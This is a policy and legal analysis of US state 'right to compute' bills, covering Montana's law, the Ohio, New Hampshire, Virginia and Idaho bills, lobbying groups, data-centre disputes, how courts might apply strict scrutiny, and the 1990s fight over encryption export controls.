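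ALEC Action, ALEC's advocacy affiliate, argues in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the bill leaves room for regulation and that its definitions "explicitly permit" efforts to stop scams, deepfakes and data-centre nuisances. That claim is too strong, because a rule that serves one of these interests would still have to be narrowly tailored. The Senate sent the bill to interim study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) docket.

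The earlier constitutional amendment, the New Hampshire General Court's *Constitutional Amendment Concurrent Resolution 6* (2025), was two sentences long. The first provided that the right of individuals to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" was not to be infringed, wording familiar from the Second Amendment. The second barred "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right". The sentences fit together poorly, because the first forbids infringement and the second implies that reasonable burdens are allowed. Lee and Castro write that the Montana, New Hampshire and Idaho measures all require a compelling interest and the least restrictive means, but the amendment contained neither requirement. It also named no exceptions, so judges would have had to work out the limits themselves. The House rejected it by voice vote, according to LegiScan's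 *Bill Texts* (2026).

#### Ohio

The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* restrains state agencies and local governments but exempts the Ohio General Assembly. Legislators could therefore still pass a law on frontier developers, while an agency or a city could not easily write such a rule on its own. The exemption does not fully protect such a law, because the bill also bars agencies from enforcing any law that restricts computing without a compelling interest, and most statutes depend on an agency to enforce them. A company could challenge the law on that basis, though a court would probably let the later, more specific statute prevail.

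In other ways the bill is more favourable to developers than Montana's Act. It explicitly protects the "development" and "deployment" of computational resources, as well as their use and possession. It has no clause about infringement, so any restriction by an agency or local government has to meet the test. But that test is somewhat easier for governments to meet. It omits "demonstrably necessary", and the standard is whether the government could achieve its aim "without burdening" lawful computing, rather than whether less restrictive means are available, as in Montana. Ohio's infrastructure duty is also stricter, because the operator must implement a policy that conforms to a recognised framework, while Montana only requires developing a policy that considers one.

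The libertarian Reason Foundation supported the bill but thought its exceptions were too wide. In its October 2025 testimony, *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute*, it objected that the exception for deepfakes doesn't specify whose conduct the state may punish. A legislator could use the exception to penalise the company that made a model for someone else's misuse of it, and the foundation argues that no company could comply with such a law. Montana's wording avoids the problem by referring to a person who knowingly distributes the material. The foundation also objected to the exception for public nuisances. It feared that a hostile town could wait until a company had built a data centre and then pass ordinances to raise the company's energy rates and extract revenue.

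The foundation's points about the drafting are fair, but it overstates what the exceptions would allow. Any rule that relied on them would still have to be narrowly tailored, and a rule that no company could obey would be unlikely to pass. Ohio's wording would also allow a sensible kind of rule that Montana's list doesn't clearly cover, such as requiring makers of image generators to block sexual pictures of real children.

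The committee kept the deepfake exception unchanged but narrowed the one for nuisances. The introduced bill recognised an interest in "preventing and remediating" nuisances from data centres, according to the legislative research staff's *H.B. 392 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson, 2025). The amended version covers only remediating them. This does little to address the foundation's fear about what towns would do after construction, and it weakens the case for acting before a nuisance begins. The committee also added an interest in governing how public employees use AI. It reported the amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. As of August, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page did not show that the full House had passed it.

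#### Virginia and Idaho

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) would have given the right the most legal force. It explicitly names strict scrutiny and requires the least restrictive means. Unlike Montana's Act, it would have let a person whose rights a government violated sue to block the rule and recover actual damages, plus legal fees if they substantially won. The bill does not list compelling interests, so a court would have to rely on earlier case law to decide what counts.

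The bill is also more precise about local government. Cities and counties could not require approval before someone deploys an AI system for a lawful purpose, unless state or federal law expressly authorised them to. They would keep their ordinary powers over zoning, noise and building safety at data centres, which might have prevented a dispute like the one in Missoula. Another clause specifies that the right is not a defence to a crime.

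The bill would require operators of AI-run infrastructure to follow their risk policies, review them at least once a year and certify each year that they comply. In return, it would protect them from some claims for damages under state law, though not from claims for injury or death. The duty would cover only systems that run "without contemporaneous human oversight", so a utility could avoid it by having an employee monitor the system. The bill would also treat cryptocurrency and other digital assets as personal property and require a warrant before the government can demand a password or encryption key. In February 2026, a House committee put the bill off to the next session, and LegiScan lists it as dead.

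Idaho's bill, as quoted in Byte Back's *Idaho bill would prohibit AI regulation*, would stop state and local governments from making or enforcing laws with the "express or practical effect of constraining the development, training, or use of" AI. Lee and Castro add that the bill treats computation as a form of personal expression. It is narrower than Montana's Act in that it covers only AI. But it has no balancing test, so a government could not keep a rule by proving that it was necessary.

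However, the Idaho Freedom Foundation (2025) points out that AI would still be subject to the rules for any "general purpose technology". It isn't clear how this fits with the ban on laws that constrain AI in practice. A privacy law that applied to every business could still limit the data available for training, and Idaho could seemingly enforce it under the first provision but not the second. The question never reached a court, since the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill 1067* (2025) page lists no action after the bill went to the State Affairs Committee on February 10, 2025.

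## How the bills have been promoted, passed and stopped

Idaho's bill stalled on February 10, 2025. Less than three weeks later, the Montana Senate passed its own right-to-compute bill with no votes against. Montana's is still the only one of these bills to become law. Of the others, only New Hampshire's HB 1124 has passed a chamber.

### Montana's votes

Senator Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced Senate Bill 212 on January 24, 2025. A Senate committee heard it within a week and approved it in late February with the amendment that removed the shutdown requirement. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on April 16.

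Whether the Act had bipartisan support depends on which vote one looks at. Montana Free Press recorded these roll calls:

| Vote (2025) | Republicans, for–against | Democrats, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, final vote, March 1 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| House committee, March 21 | 12–0 | 8–0 |
| House, second reading, March 27 | 58–0 | 3–39 |
| House, final vote, March 28 | 58–0 | 3–38 |

All eight Democrats on the House committee voted for the bill. Six days later, only three Democrats in the full House voted for it, so at least five of the eight must have changed their votes. The tracker lists no House amendment between the two votes, so new wording probably doesn't explain the change. Republicans had enough votes to pass the bill on their own.

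The Senate vote was bipartisan, and the House vote was nearly party-line. The amendment that removed the shutdown requirement doesn't seem to have divided the parties, because every Senate Democrat voted for the amended bill.

### The earlier "right to mine"

Zolnikov had tried a similar strategy with his 2023 law on cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn digital coins by running computers around the clock, which takes a lot of electricity, and noise from the cooling fans can disturb neighbours. Missoula County had responded by requiring miners to offset their power use with new renewable energy. The law limited such local rules and barred electricity rates that unfairly singled out miners. Arkansas passed a similar law the same year, and the Satoshi Action Fund, a Bitcoin advocacy group, promoted such laws as protecting a "right to mine".

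These laws were mostly about equal treatment. A town could still restrict a mine if it restricted comparable businesses equally. A right to compute is broader, because a government may have to justify a restriction on computers even if it treats everyone alike. The amendment that Representative Ammon proposed in New Hampshire combined a general right to use computers with a ban on "discriminatory rates", which looks like a provision from a mining law.

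After residents complained about noise from new mines, the Arkansas legislature added noise controls and a state licensing requirement in 2024. It could cut back the miners' protection with an ordinary law because the protection was statutory.

### The organisations behind the campaign

The Frontier Institute belongs to the State Policy Network, an association of free-market think tanks that also includes the Mackinac Center in Michigan and the Buckeye Institute in Ohio. Through the network, a policy that succeeds in one state can quickly reach sympathetic researchers in others. ALEC plays a similar role for legislators, more than 2,000 of whom are members. Businesses can donate to it.

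ALEC based its model Right to Compute Act on Montana's law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes how closely the two match, and Morabito (2026), in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, ALEC's guide for legislators, credits Montana with helping to inspire the model. The toolkit places the act first among seven model policies, ahead of a ban on taxes that single out AI. It gives legislators a one-page summary of each policy and offers help from ALEC's staff.

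Morabito argues that states need such laws because they are trying to regulate AI at a staggering rate. By ALEC's count, legislators introduced about 130 AI bills in 2023 and well over 1,000 in 2025. About 118 of the 2025 bills became law. These figures overstate the threat to computing because they include bills to study AI and bills on deepfakes, a subject on which ALEC has two model laws of its own.

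The toolkit also urges legislators not to rely on "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives", and says the right would make agencies concentrate on "tangible, proven threats". The text of the model bill does not require such a narrow view of acceptable regulation. A court could find a rule demonstrably necessary based on experiments or expert evidence about a harm that has not yet happened. If judges adopted ALEC's view, rules against catastrophic misuse or loss of control would be among the hardest to defend.

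Americans for Prosperity, the campaign group founded by Charles and David Koch, supported Montana's bill and now recommends it to other states. The group's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* describes the law as making government prove that it has "a legitimate interest" in regulating computation. This seriously understates Montana's Act, which requires a compelling interest. A legitimate interest is roughly what rational basis review already requires. A legislator who relied on the playbook could vote for strict scrutiny without realising it.

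The Abundance Institute and the R Street Institute supply much of the campaign's expert testimony. *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (Thierer, 2026), written for an Ohio committee, compares American technology policy with Europe's. Thierer says America has 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies and Europe has two, and he credits America's freedom to innovate for the difference. He warns that heavy regulation could also make the country lose its race with China.

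Regulation may explain part of the gap with Europe, but American companies also had more venture capital and a huge home market with one main language. The comparison also gives this bill little support, because American companies built their lead while courts reviewed most business regulation under the lenient rational basis test and no state recognized a right to compute. Thierer's history supports light regulation by legislators more than it supports strict scrutiny by judges.

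### What the critics counted

The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state interference with local government, found 12 bills in nine states that would limit local rules on AI. Only five were right-to-compute measures, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds*. Others explicitly barred local regulation of AI, and bills in Georgia and Florida would have stopped local governments from using AI made in certain foreign countries. The Georgia and Florida bills restrict access to AI, so the total of 12 overstates the size of the right-to-compute campaign.

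Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the centre, told Route Fifty that nobody has an absolute right to do anything. Zellers argued that just as laws against smoking indoors protect other people's health, government should be able to limit a right to compute when it has a legitimate reason, such as protecting older people from scams. Zellers also blamed "corporate special interests" that want to build data centres and sell AI without limits.

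ALEC answers that the right was never absolute. Testifying for New Hampshire's bill in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) told legislators not to mistake the bill for a "blank check" for bad actors, and pointed to its list of compelling interests. This answers the smoking example, since a government could probably defend a smoking ban even under strict scrutiny. But it doesn't settle the main disagreement, which is whether the government's reason must be compelling, as ALEC wants, or only legitimate, as Zellers would accept.

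The charge of corporate influence is plausible but hard to prove from the public record. ALEC develops its technology policies in a task force where legislators sit with private industry representatives. But no AI company appears among the witnesses in Ohio, and the idea for New Hampshire's amendment came from a libertarian activist, so companies may benefit from a law they did little to promote.

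### New Hampshire's two unanimous committees

Ammon's constitutional amendment would have needed approval from three-fifths of the members of each chamber and then two-thirds of voters. HB 1124, as an ordinary bill, needed only simple majorities, and it advanced easily at first. The House commerce committee approved it 15–0 on March 3, 2026, and the House passed it by voice vote eight days later.

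The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, which voted 5–0 in May to send it to interim study. The full Senate agreed by voice vote the same day. Interim study lets a committee keep examining a subject after the session, but in the second year of New Hampshire's two-year legislative term, the bill itself cannot come back for a vote. The motion is therefore often a polite way to reject a bill.

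The New Hampshire General Court's docket doesn't give a reason for the Senate's vote to send the bill to study. The change of committee may have mattered, though this is a guess. A commerce committee is likely to ask whether a bill will attract business, while a judiciary committee is more likely to ask how courts would apply it, and applying strict scrutiny to every rule about computers would demand a lot of courts. Senators who liked the idea but wanted better drafting could also have voted for study. Both chambers used voice votes, so no roll call shows whether the parties disagreed.

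Virginia's bill had already died in committee by then, and South Carolina's lapsed in committee when the state's two-year session ended. Gizmodo attributed the South Carolina bill to South Dakota, apparently by mistake.

### Ohio's hearings

Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced Ohio's bill on July 7, 2025. The House Technology and Innovation Committee held five hearings on it between October 2025 and June 2026. Apart from the two sponsors, the Ohio House of Representatives lists ten witnesses:

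- Six supporters came from the Abundance Institute, the Buckeye Institute, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.
- Three "interested parties", who formally took neither side, came from the Reason Foundation, the American Consumer Institute and a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University.
- The only opponent was Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group.

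The Reason Foundation was officially neutral but had endorsed the bill while asking for narrower exceptions. The list includes no AI safety organisation, although the bill would make it harder for Ohio's agencies to write safety rules. It also includes no city or county, although the bill would bind all of them. Legislators therefore heard a well-organised case for the right and very little about what it might prevent.

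The cities objected later, in July 2026, after the committee had already sent the bill to the full House. The Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse* (2026) warned that cities would have to defend "routine zoning conditions" by showing a compelling interest of the highest order. The mayors expected costly lawsuits that would discourage towns from planning ahead.

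The mayors exaggerate a little when they say the bill would broadly preempt local zoning, because a town could keep any rule that passed the test. But their worry about cost is reasonable, since a small town may drop a defensible rule because it can't afford a court fight with a company that has far more money for lawyers.

### Data centres and electricity bills

The mayors' objection reflected a rapid fall in public support for local data centres. They cite an Embold Research survey in which 21 per cent of Americans supported building them nearby, down from 43 per cent a year earlier. Ohio residents had financial reasons to be angry. Baram (2026) reports for Capital & Main that the state's average electricity bill rose 55 per cent between July 2021 and July 2026, far more than the national average. Voters could see data centres being built, though these are only one possible cause of the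 increase.

Ohio was also giving data centres a sales tax exemption, which cost the state nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to the Ohio Mayors Alliance. Earlier projections were about $136 million a year. WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026) found that Amazon, Meta and Google have contracts exempting any facility they build in the state until at least the mid-2050s. Legislators drafted House Bill 646 to make data centres pay for their own electrical infrastructure and to limit local tax breaks. The bill stalled in June because the two chambers couldn't agree on the sales tax exemption. That same week, the House committee approved the Right to Compute Act.

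Demetriou has sponsored bills on both sides of this debate. Ohio House's *State Representatives Demetriou, Workman Introduce Legislation Addressing Public Costs and Community Impacts* (2026) announced a February bill to ban public subsidies for new data centres and keep the centres away from prime farmland and residential neighbourhoods. Its cosponsor, Heidi Workman, is vice chair of the committee that was then considering the Right to Compute Act. The two bills are legally compatible because the right would bind cities and agencies but not the legislature. If both passed, the state could decide where data centres may go, but a town that wanted a similar rule would have to prove that it served a compelling interest.

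In Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, for example, trustees imposed a nine-month moratorium on new data centres after residents complained of a constant buzz from two Amazon facilities. A former trustee told a local radio station that the noise might be within the legal limit but was still unpleasant. Under the Ohio bill, the township could defend the moratorium by citing its interest in remedying a nuisance. But the moratorium wouldn't quieten the existing facilities, and a company could argue that a noise limit would be a narrower solution.

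The backlash has also produced a competing claim of rights. In August, Congressman Ro Khanna introduced a resolution called the Data Center Bill of Rights, under which residents near a data centre would hold the rights, rather than the owners of the machines. TechRadar's *A step too far?* says the resolution calls for a 2,500-foot buffer around homes.

In November, Ohio voters sided with the residents and passed all 21 local ballot questions restricting or banning data centres, Donaldson (2026) reports in *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*. The Right to Compute Act would not repeal these measures by name, but it would bar local governments from enforcing any restriction that failed its test. Legislators who vote for it now would risk overriding decisions their constituents have just made.

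The Ohio House of Representatives had not voted on the bill by July and has not recorded a vote since. The bill will die at the end of December unless both chambers pass it by then. Legislative leaders have talked mainly about reviving House Bill 646. *Voters want data center regulation* (Stein, 2026), a statement from the think tank Policy Matters Ohio, names three other bills that could weaken the next governor's power to regulate data centres, but not the Right to Compute Act. That governor will be Amy Acton, a Democrat. She supports a moratorium on data centres that don't meet conditions on cost, labour and the environment, according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?* If Fischer and Demetriou try again in 2027, they will need Acton's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

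## How a statutory right to compute would work in court

No court is known to have applied Montana's Right to Compute Act by early December 2026, but a lawsuit filed on November 4 could produce the first ruling. CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, is suing the city over an October ordinance meant to keep data centres from expanding there. City staff said the ordinance closed a "loophole" by broadening the definition of a data centre (Weiss, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026). The old rules allowed data centres that took up less than half of a facility, and CubCloud's computers fill about a fifth of its building (MATR, *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules*, 2026). The new definition depends on the equipment a business uses, regardless of floor area.

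Until a court rules, officials have to guess what the Act allows. After Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, residents asked the county to block it. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair, Mark Morse, told Vanderby. Two other lawsuits have not settled this because they were about the deadline for petition signatures. Residents of Yellowstone and Butte-Silver Bow counties had tried to put measures on the ballot that would require voters' approval for new data centres. The Yellowstone residents lost (KXLF, *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures for Yellowstone County data center*). In Butte-Silver Bow, a judge temporarily stopped the county from rejecting the petition (Drew, 2026, *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*).

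### Bringing a claim

Montana courts first require anyone who sues under the Act to show a past, present or threatened harm that a ruling could fix. CubCloud can probably meet this test because it has a building in Missoula and says the ordinance prevents it from expanding. A company with only a vague plan to build in Montana probably could not.

The plaintiff also needs a way to sue, which the Act doesn't provide. The main federal civil rights statute doesn't provide one either, because it covers only rights under federal law. The most likely route is Montana's declaratory judgment law, which lets a person whose rights are affected by an ordinance ask a judge whether the ordinance is valid.

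The plaintiff then has to show that the government restricted the ability to use a computational resource for a lawful purpose. If the judge adopts the narrow reading of the Act, the plaintiff must also show that the restriction infringes a fundamental right to property or free expression. Missoula could argue that zoning decides where a business may operate and infringes neither right. It could also argue that a company is not one of the "citizens" whose rights the Act protects.

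If CubCloud gets past these points, Missoula has to justify its ordinance. CubCloud's lawyers say the city has no compelling interest and did not tailor the rule narrowly. One of them, Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, argues that the city targeted data centres because it "considers them the wrong type of business" (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Roland says a rule that covers CubCloud cannot be narrowly aimed at noise, light or pollution. This argument is good if CubCloud's building is quiet and clean, since the city could have limited noise and pollution directly.

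A winning plaintiff could get a declaration that the ordinance is invalid and an injunction against enforcing it. The plaintiff is less likely to recover money, because the Act doesn't mention damages or legal fees and another Montana statute gives local governments immunity for their councils' legislative acts. By contrast, a lawsuit over a moratorium in Hill County, Texas, seeks $100 million on the theory that the county took private property (K&L Gates, *Machines Fight Back*, 2026).

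Without damages or guaranteed legal fees, few individuals could afford to enforce the right unless someone else paid their lawyers. CubCloud's lawyers come through the Big Sky Legal Project, which the Goldwater Institute runs with the Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the Act. The Frontier Institute's president, Kendall Cotton, said in an announcement carried by westernmt.news that the project would help Montanans "regardless of their means". A family with a home server might therefore find a lawyer, but the project can choose cases that suit its campaign.

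### How often governments win

Lawyers used to call strict scrutiny "fatal in fact", meaning that almost no law survived it. The legal scholar Adam Winkler tested this in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006) by collecting the published decisions in which federal courts at every level applied strict scrutiny between 1990 and 2003. The courts applied the test 459 times, and the government won 30 per cent of the time.

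The results varied with the right at stake and the level of government. Governments won about 22 per cent of the free speech cases but 59 per cent of the religious liberty cases. About half of federal laws survived, compared with only 17 per cent of local ones. The low survival rate for local laws is worrying for towns in Montana, which are the most obvious targets of the Act.

These numbers are a rough guide at best. They come from federal courts applying the US Constitution, and they leave out unpublished decisions and laws that governments repealed to avoid a lawsuit. The religious cases may be the most informative, because many involved ordinary rules that happened to burden someone's religion, and a right to compute would also subject many ordinary rules to strict scrutiny. Judges may then relax the test to avoid striking down a great deal of routine regulation.

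### The religious freedom statutes

Legislatures have created strict scrutiny by statute before. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not usually exempt religious people from laws that apply to everyone. Congress responded in 1993 with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Under that law, if a person shows that the government has substantially burdened their religious exercise, the government must prove that applying the rule to that person is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Court ruled in 1997 that Congress could not impose this test on the states, and about 30 states have since passed their own versions.

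*Religious Liberty After Gonzales* (2010), by the law professor Christopher Lund, surveyed the 16 state religious freedom statutes then in force and found surprisingly little litigation. Some of the statutes had produced no reported decisions, and in many states claimants had rarely or never won. This was partly because some judges set a high bar for what counts as a substantial burden, and some legislatures had excluded subjects such as prisons or required claimants to give the government advance notice.

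The federal statute seems to have made more difference while it applied to the states. *Religious Regulation and the Courts* (2001), by the sociologists John Wybraniec and Roger Finke, found that claimants won under 30 per cent of religious freedom cases after *Smith* and about 45 per cent once Congress had passed the statute. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as lawyers bringing different cases, but it suggests that a statute can change how judges decide.

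State versions have also defeated local zoning. In *Barr v. City of Sinton* (2009), a Texas pastor offered housing to men leaving prison, and the city passed an ordinance that barred such homes within 1,000 feet of a church, school or residence. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the pastor. The city had cited a general interest in public safety, but the court required evidence about this particular ministry. CubCloud would want a Montana judge to require the same kind of evidence from Missoula.

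The religious statutes, however, require a claimant to show a substantial burden on a sincere religious practice before strict scrutiny applies. On the broad reading of Montana's Act, any restriction on computing is enough, so more plaintiffs would reach strict scrutiny. Many would be companies with more to spend on lawyers than the usual religious claimant. A judge who found this unworkable could adopt the narrow reading, and the words about infringing fundamental rights would then limit claims in much the same way as "substantial burden".

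Montana passed its own religious freedom statute in 2021, which expressly lets people raise a violation as a claim or a defence in court. The legislature therefore had a model for an enforceable statutory right, but it left such a provision out of the Right to Compute Act.

### What a later legislature can do

The main weakness of a statutory right is that it does not bind the legislature that created it. Suppose Montana's legislators decide in 2027 to require a permit for training very large AI models. They could repeal the Right to Compute Act or write an exception into it. They could also pass the permit law and leave the Act unchanged, since a court would normally apply the newer and more specific statute where the two conflict. As a precaution, they could add a finding that the permit is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

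The right covers only "lawful purposes", and the legislature decides what is lawful. It could also make unlicensed training of large models a crime, then argue that the right no longer covers it. A city probably couldn't do the same by ordinance, because if it could, the Act would never restrain a city.

The right is therefore strongest against cities, counties and state agencies, which must obey state statutes. Some critics argue that this makes it not much of a right. Free speech is valuable largely because it protects people the government dislikes, including from the legislature, but legislators can override a right to compute at any time, so it mostly gives the state more control over its own cities and agencies. The list of compelling interests also consists of things most voters would like to regulate, such as fraud, deepfakes and noisy data centres, so the right may be weakest for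 the unpopular users who need it most.

Montana's recent history fits this argument. The state's earlier cryptocurrency law required Missoula to allow mining in certain districts and treat it like a data centre, according to the Missoula Current. When Missoula County paused data-centre construction in July 2026, Commissioner Josh Slotnick warned that the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done" (Drew 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*).

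But a limit on cities can still protect people. A resident whose town bans home servers is better off with the Act, even if the legislature could impose the same ban. Agencies and local governments also write many of the rules people encounter, and a legislature can override the right only in public. The criticism is much stronger for AI safety, where the most important state rules have come from legislatures.

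Supporters such as Kevin Frazier, in his essay for Appleseed AI, argue that the Act can restrain the legislature too. Their argument depends on the Act's findings that tie computing to the state constitution's property and free expression clauses. If judges accept that connection, a company could challenge a new statute under the constitution, and no later statute could take that claim away.

Montana's courts enforce the constitution against the legislature. In May 2026, a district judge blocked a 2025 law that would have cut eight hours of voter registration on Election Day. The Native American Rights Fund, whose lawyers fought the law, says the state could not offer a compelling interest to justify it. But the state constitution expressly protects voting and doesn't mention computing.

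Montana courts have some precedent for finding an unlisted right in the property clause. In *Wadsworth v. State* (1996), the Montana Supreme Court held that the same section of the constitution protects the opportunity to pursue employment, and it applied strict scrutiny to a rule against outside work by state property appraisers. But in *Montana Cannabis Industry Association v. State* (2012), the court refused to extend this into a right to do a particular job free of regulation. A judge might treat computing the same way, as something the constitution protects in general but the legislature can regulate.

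The findings could persuade a judge in a close case, but a judge doesn't have to accept them. A statute cannot change what the constitution means, so if the constitution protects computing, it did so before the Act. Frazier's description of the Act as a restraint on the legislature is therefore mostly a prediction about how judges will read the constitution.

### A data-centre moratorium in Montana

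Suppose a Montana city stops approving new data centres for one year while its planners study noise, water and electricity. A company has already bought land there and applied to build a 30-megawatt facility.

The city's moratorium resembles the one in Missoula County, which applies outside the city of Missoula. The county's moratorium lasts up to a year, and the county can extend it once, according to Fairbanks in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. The county had to justify the moratorium by identifying an emergency, and it had to begin a study within 30 days. A county attorney said the county has no power to ban data centres permanently.

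The company in this example can probably sue, because it owns a site and the city has stopped processing its application. Krambu, an Idaho company that applied to build a 29-megawatt data centre in Missoula County, would have had more trouble, because the property's owner withdrew support just before the commissioners voted. A judge could have found that the loss of the site, rather than the moratorium, caused Krambu's injury.

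The city might then argue that the Act protects computers, and that a moratorium on construction only restricts the use of land. The company would have a good argument that the Act covers data-centre rules too, because its definition of computational resources includes "infrastructure" and its list of compelling interests includes nuisances from data centres. There would be little reason to list that interest if the Act did not cover such rules.

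On the narrow reading, the company must still show that the moratorium infringes a fundamental right, and it would probably fail. Courts usually give cities wide freedom over zoning, and in a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking of property.

On the broad reading, the city has to prove a compelling interest. Preventing noise is the easiest to establish, because the Act expressly lets governments "prevent or abate" common-law nuisances from data centres. Missoula County could also cite the noise problems that a cryptocurrency mine caused there between 2017 and 2020. Contaminated water could qualify as a nuisance too. Heavy electricity use is harder to fit, because a higher power bill is not a common-law nuisance. This could be a serious problem for the county, whose planning director said the emergency was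 mainly about energy and water consumption. The county would have to persuade a judge that protecting those supplies is also an interest of the highest order.

The hardest question is whether the city needs to stop all construction. The company would propose milder rules, such as a noise limit at the property line, a cap on water use, or case-by-case review of applications. The city would reply that it can't write sensible limits until it has studied the problem, and that a facility built in the meantime could be there for decades. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause on very large facilities, but a much weaker one for a blanket pause that also covers a business with a few racks of servers. It would be weaker still for a two-year moratorium like the one a Missoula council member is preparing to propose for heavy industrial zones.

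The timing favours the city. A case could easily take more than a year, and the judge might dismiss it as moot once the moratorium ended. The company would therefore need a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the rule while the case continues. If the judge refused one, the city would get most of what it wanted even if its legal arguments were weak.

In states without such a statute, the company would usually have a harder case. In the Beacon Center's Tennessee lawsuit, *ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County*, the challengers argue that a county's ban on data centres has no rational connection to public health and safety. A plausible worry about noise could be enough to defeat that argument.

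### The same moratorium in Ohio

Ohio's bill, which is not law, would change several of these steps. But like Montana's Act, it does not create its own right to sue, so the company would again have to rely on the state's general law on declaratory judgments. The Reason Foundation nevertheless told legislators that the right to compute would give innovators "a right of redress".

The company would reach strict scrutiny more easily because the bill has no clause about infringement for a judge to read narrowly. The bill also protects "any person", which normally includes corporations under Ohio law.

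The city would then have trouble relying on the nuisance exception, because the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Amendment No. AM_136_1295* removed the word "Preventing" from it. In July 2026, for example, Cleveland's council paused new standalone data centres for three months, with an option to extend the pause for three more. Cleveland had no hyperscale standalone data centres at the time, according to Cleveland City Hall's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026), so there was no existing nuisance from one to remedy. The bill's list of interests is probably not exhaustive, but the company could argue that legislators had considered prevention and rejected it.

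Ohio's text gives the city an argument that Montana's lacks. It recognises an interest in the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure, whether or not AI controls it. If engineers could show that a large data centre might overload the local grid or waterworks, the city could rely on that listed interest. Cleveland's pause would also be easier to defend as narrow than a year-long blanket ban, because it was short and applied only to data centres that are a site's principal use.

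An Ohio city could even challenge the law itself. The state constitution gives cities "home rule", which lets them make their own health and safety regulations unless these conflict with the state's general laws. In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court struck down a statute that prevented cities from using zoning to keep out manufactured homes. It held that a law is not "general" if it limits what cities may regulate but sets no rule of conduct for citizens. The central sentence of the Ohio bill seems to have the same defect. The state would respond that the bill's duty on infrastructure operators is a rule for citizens, and would cite a later decision that upheld a state law overriding city gun rules.

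Townships lack this constitutional protection. Montana's cities have no equivalent defence either, because state law overrides even their self-government powers.

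## How encryption software came to be protected as speech

Campaigners for a right to compute can point to an earlier success in the 1990s, when programmers, civil liberties lawyers and software companies fought federal limits on encryption software and mostly won. The government relaxed the limits itself, largely for commercial reasons. Courts gave computer code some First Amendment protection, and people often sum up the result as "code is speech", but no lasting appellate decision struck the limits down.

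Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition because armies use it to hide their plans, and because its spread abroad would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages.

Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but they needed a State Department licence to export it. Encryption's strength depends partly on key length, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used keys of about 40 bits, which allow roughly a trillion possibilities. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 networked computers.

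### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He had been alarmed by a Senate bill that urged communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Other people posted PGP on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries.

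In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why, so no court ruled on whether putting a program on the internet counts as exporting it.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, which other software translates into object code, the form a computer runs. The government did not apply its munitions rules to printed books, so a reader abroad could buy the book, scan its pages and rebuild the program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version in 1997.

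In April 1993, the Clinton administration tried a different approach by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let investigators listen in. Each chip would have its own key, with two federal agencies each holding half. At the start of a call, the chip would send the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own key could recover it. Police with legal authority could get both halves from the agencies, recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

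Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this in 1994. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to check that the block was genuine. Blaze showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed the check, which took less than an hour on average. The two parties would then have strong encryption, while investigators would find useless data instead of the key. The delay made the method awkward for phone calls, but it was practical for email.

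Blaze had not broken the encryption itself, and the government could have fixed the flaw he found by using a longer checksum. Clipper's more basic problem was that few customers wanted a phone whose keys the US government held, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. The administration gave up on the chip within a few years but kept pressing companies to build in a way for officials to recover keys.

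### Commerce takes over

In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed licences for strong products. Companies could sell software with 56-bit keys abroad if they promised to develop key recovery. The new rules exempted printed source code but not the same code in electronic form.

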